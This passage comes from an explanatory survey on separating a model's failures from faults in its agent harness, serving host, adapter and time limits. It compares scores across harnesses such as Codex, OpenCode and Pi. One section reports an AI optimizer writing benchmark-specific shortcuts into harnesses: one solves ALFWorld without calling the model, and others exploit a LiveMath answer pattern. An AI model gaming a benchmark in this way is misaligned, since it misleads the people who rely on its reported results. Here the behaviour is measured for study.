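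Mingbird detects loops and checks output for these models because they don't reliably do either themselves. It had the highest average with models from two families, so the gain is specific to a class of models rather than to one model. Wang and Huang could not tell whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. They also wrote the harness, tasks and scorer, so their large margins need independent confirmation. On τ²-bench, an outside benchmark for customer service, Mingbird ranked first or tied for first in all three domains.

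### Answers written into the harness

The main objection to automatic improvement is that a rising score may come from the optimizer learning the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to measure this. They divide the gain between the starting harness and the edited one into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

O is overfitting, measured as the points lost when the researchers disable any benchmark-specific shortcuts they find in the edited harness. T is the effect of extra computation, measured as the points the starting harness gains when given as many model calls or tokens as the edited one. G is whatever remains. Some shortcuts may go unnoticed, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on general improvement.

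They applied this to three improvement methods and 11 models. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

The most extreme results came from ALFWorld, the household text game described earlier, where overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain on average. The edited harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B solved every task without calling the model, so its perfect score does not measure the model's ability. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, with a table of where each object is usually found and fixed steps for heating, cooling or cleaning it.

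Ordinary held-out tasks did not expose the problem, because ALFWorld builds all its tasks from the same patterns. The harnesses scored almost perfectly even on types of task the researchers had withheld. The optimizer, Claude Opus 4.8, may have written knowledge of ALFWorld from its training into the code.

The mathematics test LiveMath had a simpler flaw. Of the 35 questions used for improvement, 21 had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. In all 21, the option that said this was the right answer. All three methods found the pattern. On new questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B then correctly answered all 53 that contained such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

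Software repair seems less vulnerable to such shortcuts. Ding and colleagues found no overfitting in four of the five significant gains on SWE-bench Verified, and in the fifth, overfitting accounted for 23% of the gain. But in two of the five, the edited harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so a gain without an obvious shortcut can still fail to carry over to new tasks.

Ding and colleagues did not examine Self-Harness or Reinforcement Building. Of the two, Reinforcement Building is better protected against overfitting because its training projects don't appear in the test benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B also improved on two harder benchmarks, from 40.2% to 70.7% and from 5.3% to 18.5%. But in all three benchmarks, the agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and can rerun it to check each patch, so the gains may be smaller for vulnerabilities that come without such an input.

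## How to tell a model's failure from a harness's

A benchmark score measures a model and a harness together, so how useful it is for judging the model alone depends on what the reader wants to know.

A team that plans to use a model in OpenCode needs the model's score in OpenCode, under ordinary time limits and with any faults the team's developers would encounter. A safety evaluator may instead want to estimate the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it could help with a cyberattack. The evaluator should try several harnesses, repair faults in the connection and use the best score. Even then, the result is a lower bound, because the model might score higher in a harness that wasn't tested.

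The two answers can differ a lot. In DeepSeek's own DeepSWE tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost 9 points lower in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The team should plan on the lower score. The evaluator should start from the higher one but rerun the harness that produced it, preferably on new tasks, because picking the highest of several scores favours lucky runs.

Many leaderboards run every model in one fixed harness. This gives all models the same conditions, but the ranking may hold only in that harness.

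### Sorting attempts by how they end

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models in four third-party harnesses, with four attempts at each task. They sorted the attempts by how they ended, but did not attribute individual failures to the model or the harness, although the paper's subtitle raises that question. Some attempts crashed or ran out of time. Others stopped normally but left nothing the benchmark could grade, such as an empty patch. The rest finished cleanly, meaning they stopped normally and left a gradeable result, right or wrong.

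The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the task, with the percentage that finished cleanly in brackets. The tasks are the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks that Liu and Han used.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 (99.4) | 32.2 (99.4) | 35.6 (94.4) | 36.1 (99.4) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 (47.8) | 62.8 (95.0) | 52.2 (87.2) | 30.6 (70.6) |
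| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 (25.6) | 48.9 (95.0) | 42.2 (96.1) | 10.6 (39.4) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 (80.6) | 22.2 (88.9) | 25.0 (92.2) | 26.7 (98.3) |

A leaderboard would put Qwen 16 points above Kimi if it used only Codex, but 27 points below Kimi if it used only OpenCode.

The DeepSeek model finished cleanly in at least 94% of attempts in every harness but still failed about two thirds of the time. In most of these failures, it finished but produced a wrong fix. This happened at a similar rate in every harness, which suggests that the model is the cause. Kimi's low score in Codex suggests a harness problem, because the same model solved more than four times as many tasks in OpenCode.

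Crashes and empty patches don't explain all of Kimi's loss in Codex. Of its 180 attempts there, 71 finished cleanly and 19 solved the task, so at most 27% of the clean attempts succeeded, compared with at least 46% in OpenCode. Pairing Kimi with Codex also seems to have made its finished work worse, unless the attempts that finished there were on harder tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate whether a pair has a problem of its own, beyond the average problems of its model and its harness:

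excess = pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Kimi finishes cleanly less often than the other models, and Codex has a lower clean-finish rate than the average harness here, but Kimi in Codex does about 20 points worse than those two facts predict (39.4 − 64.0 − 76.9 + 81.8 = −19.7). This difference depends on what else is in the comparison, and without the DeepSeek model it is −17.6.

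How well a model works in a harness also depends on the task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long jobs that must leave an application in an exact final state, Codex was the best of the four harnesses for every model. Kimi solved 54.0% of the tasks in Codex and 27.7% in OpenCode. MiniMax M3 solved 12.7% in Pi and 87.0% in Codex, more than the 76.0% OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved in Codex, its native harness. Kimi's poor results in Codex on the 45 coding tasks therefore don't show that it fails in Codex generally.

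The study's validation mostly tests whether its ranking of harnesses is stable. OpenCode ranked first across three models and six benchmarks, and it stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark, though the lower places changed. When they chose a harness for each model using only the other two models' results, they picked OpenCode every time. It was the best choice for MiniMax and Kimi, and slightly worse than Codex for Qwen. But they did not repair suspected faults and rerun the tasks, so the study shows where attempts go wrong without proving why.

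### Clean finishes that hide a fault

An attempt can finish cleanly and still fail for a reason that has little to do with the model's ability. The clearest example is Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days. ClawMark is scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

| Harness | Finished cleanly | Score | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 | 3,217,000 |
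| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 | 9,745,000 |
| Codex | 100.0% | 12.0 | 173,000 |
| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 | 56,000 |

Kimi finished most reliably in the two harnesses where it achieved almost nothing, and the token counts suggest it stopped after doing very little work. Both harnesses could handle the benchmark, since MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 52 and 63 in them. Kimi's OpenCode score shows that it could handle the benchmark too.

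Zhang and colleagues found replies in which Kimi's reasoning announced an action but the reply contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. These replies occurred in 40.5% of the attempts in Pi, 6.75% in Codex and none in the other two harnesses. Within Pi and within Codex, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so these replies probably aren't the main cause, which remains unknown. Finding it would require the model's raw output, to check whether the serving software had dropped any tool calls.

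### When the test set-up looks like a harness effect

The adapter between a harness and a benchmark can change a score more than most harness swaps do. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant harness, on 350 GitHub issues. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its patch out as text, and it solved 19.3%. With the full adapter, it edited the files directly and the benchmark's software extracted the changes, and it solved 71.2%. (The figures that Liu and Han cite from this study differ slightly.)

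The minimal adapter failed because 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code, often due to a wrong line number or a missing line break. Of those that could be applied, about 62% solved the issue. So most of the 52-point gap comes from the difficulty of writing a patch by hand in an exact format, which no OpenClaw user would ask a model to do.

Scores still differed between harnesses after each had a full adapter. Zheng and colleagues ran each model-harness pair three times and found a gap of 24.3 points between the best and worst of seven harnesses with Qwen 3.6-flash, and gaps of about 10 points with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's own harness ranked fourth of the seven with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

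A published score can also be too high. Zheng and colleagues found that the test environments for many of their tasks still contained the project's later history, including the real fix. Removing that history lowered Kimi 2.6's score by 5 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 8. A user who tests in a clean environment could mistake a drop of that size for a harness problem.

Time limits can produce even larger gaps. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With up to 32 times as long, the gap nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. An earlier abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re concludes that the harness affects speed rather than capability.

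That gap is mainly an artefact of the limit for an evaluator estimating the most a model can do, but it is real for a user who needs an answer in 20 minutes. Guo and colleagues note that official Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions must keep the default time, processor and memory limits, so the leaderboard measures performance under those limits.

These two models are closed, but time limits affect open-weight models too. In Terminus-2, most failed attempts by Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time. More time helped Qwen and Gemma solve many more tasks, but they still levelled off below the stronger models. A slow host would make such timeouts more common, and people would probably blame the harness.

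Buchanan and colleagues also had to adjust Terminus-2 for two of the open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6. By default, the harness summarises the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain, which sometimes left these models no room for another turn. The team therefore made it summarise much earlier. Without that change, a setting that suited other models would have lowered these two models' scores.

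Faults in the tasks can favour one harness over another. Zhipu AI found that a missing system package in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 environments crashed Claude Code. According to Buchanan and colleagues, fixing this and other environment faults raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Memory and processor limits usually matter less. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% when the containers could use three times the specified resources, but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources let the agent do things it otherwise couldn't, such as install large software packages. On SWE-bench,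 five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match. It tested only Claude models rigorously, so resource limits could have a larger or smaller effect on open-weight models. But they are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

### The case for mandatory disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluator discloses the harness. They accept two designs, in which the evaluator either runs every model in the same named harness or runs several models in several harnesses and reports how much the model and the harness each matter.

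One proposal is for every submission to include a "Harness Card" that lists the step and time budgets, the tools and their schemas, and the agent's permissions. The card would also describe how the harness shortens the history, when it retries or stops, what it logs and how it checks results.

The paper's main evidence is a small experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pair of model and harness. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or history compression. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also checked each step and could undo mistakes. The table shows pass rates in percent.

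| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models, mostly because the researchers chose three models for their similar leaderboard scores and designed three harnesses to differ widely. With one much weaker model, or three established harnesses, the result could easily have been the opposite. Liu and Han compared established harnesses and found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness.

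The researchers also report that two models swapped places between harnesses in six of nine cases. But within each harness, every lead except one was 3 points or less, so some of those swaps are probably due to chance.

In reply to objections, Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved, so better models may not soon manage without elaborate ones. They support having everyone use one standard harness as one valid design, but note that any standard harness suits some models better than others. They agree that separating a model from its harness is artificial in deployment, where users always run the two together, but say that anyone who ranks models still has to isolate the model's contribution.

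Even without the 7.8 ratio, Kimi's results in Codex and OpenCode are enough to justify disclosure, because they show that a score without a named harness can mislead. None of the proposed card's seven headings is devoted to serving software, though. For open-weight models, a useful card would also name the host, the precision of the weights, the chat template and the parser.

### How evaluators test open-weight models

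METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, normally uses its own general-purpose harnesses. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's default harnesses, and neither did GPT-5 in Codex. This supports using one general harness for those closed models, but it doesn't show that the same harness suits an open-weight model that learned different tools.

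When METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it used its Triframe harness and spent about one workday per model trying to get good performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models. METR says that other harnesses might draw out the models' abilities "much more effectively", so the results are best read as lower bounds on those abilities. If evaluators spend longer adapting their harness to closed models, the measured gap between open and closed models will be too large.

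Evaluators with limited staff also have to choose which models to test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. They also report that Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI acknowledges that a standard harness's design interacts with the model. Its recommended harness is better suited to comparing models fairly under fixed conditions than to estimating the most each model can do.

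CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, summarises its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking with one score per model on each benchmark, including SWE-bench Verified. It refers readers to an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models for its methods. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell how much of a difference between them comes from the model rather than the harness.

The choice of host can also affect a model's score. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, says that WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI use third-party hosts for open Chinese models. They do this to keep private test questions confidential. The post finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, and notes that poor hosting may inflate it. Makers may also have tuned their models to public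 benchmarks, which would produce the same pattern. Running a public benchmark on both the maker's API and the third-party host would help separate these explanations, because the questions would be the same.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports that its model solves 60% of a coding benchmark. A user runs the model on a private server in a third-party harness, and the model solves 80 of 200 tasks, or 40%.

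The user first confirms that both results used the same benchmark version, reasoning effort, time limit and number of attempts per task. A rerun solves 82 tasks, and 28 tasks (14%) change outcome, about the same share as in Liu and Han's reruns on hard data-analysis questions. With this much variation, a single run of each set-up couldn't reliably detect a difference below about 6 points, so the user runs every set-up twice.

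Next, the user sorts the 120 failures in the first run by what the log shows.

| Symptom | Failures |
|---|---|
| The last reply contains a tool call as plain text | 26 |
| Repeated calls to an undefined editing tool | 18 |
| The attempt reaches the time limit | 24 |
| The attempt finishes cleanly, but the tests fail | 52 |

The other 80 attempts succeeded, so 132 attempts finished cleanly and 61% of those solved the task. If the remaining 68 had succeeded at the same rate, the model would have solved about 41 more tasks, for a total of 121. The visible faults are therefore common enough to explain the whole gap, but they may not, because they could occur mostly on tasks the model would fail anyway.

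To find out, the user swaps the server and the harness separately and then together.

| Harness | Server | Solved in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party | User's own | 80 and 82 |
| Third-party | Maker's API | 101 and 99 |
| Native | User's own | 97 and 100 |
| Native | Maker's API | 118 and 120 |

The score in the last row is very close to 60%, so it reproduces the published score. On average, changing the server gains 19 tasks, changing the harness gains about 18, and changing both gains 38. The combined gain is about the sum of the separate gains, which suggests two separate faults.

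The user then returns to the original set-up and tests one repair at a time.

| Change | Solved in each run |
|---|---|
| The parser that the maker recommends | 98 and 97 |
| The editing tool from the model's training | 91 and 93 |
| Four times the time limit | 82 and 84 |

The parser accounts for most of the loss from the server, and the editing tool accounts for more than half of the loss from the harness. The longer time limit makes almost no difference, although 24 attempts had timed out. Most of those attempts were not heading toward a solution, much like the crashed tasks in Anthropic's test.

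Other results would have pointed to other causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The native harness with the maker's API also solves about 40% | The published score used different settings or was too high |
| Only the maker's API restores the score | The serving software, or a lower-precision copy of the weights |
| Only the native harness restores the score | The third-party harness or its adapter |
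| Either change alone restores the full score | A mismatch between that harness and that server, such as different names for the reasoning field |
| A second model also falls far below its published score in the same harness | The adapter, the time limit or the test environment |

About 80 tasks remain unsolved even in the native harness with the maker's API. These are the most likely to be the model's failures, but one failed attempt doesn't show that the model can't solve a task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 62.8% of the hard tasks in an average run, but 82.2% at least once in four attempts. Retrying the 80 tasks several times, in more than one harness and with a generous time limit, would give stronger evidence. If the model keeps finishing cleanly with a wrong fix, the model is the likely cause.
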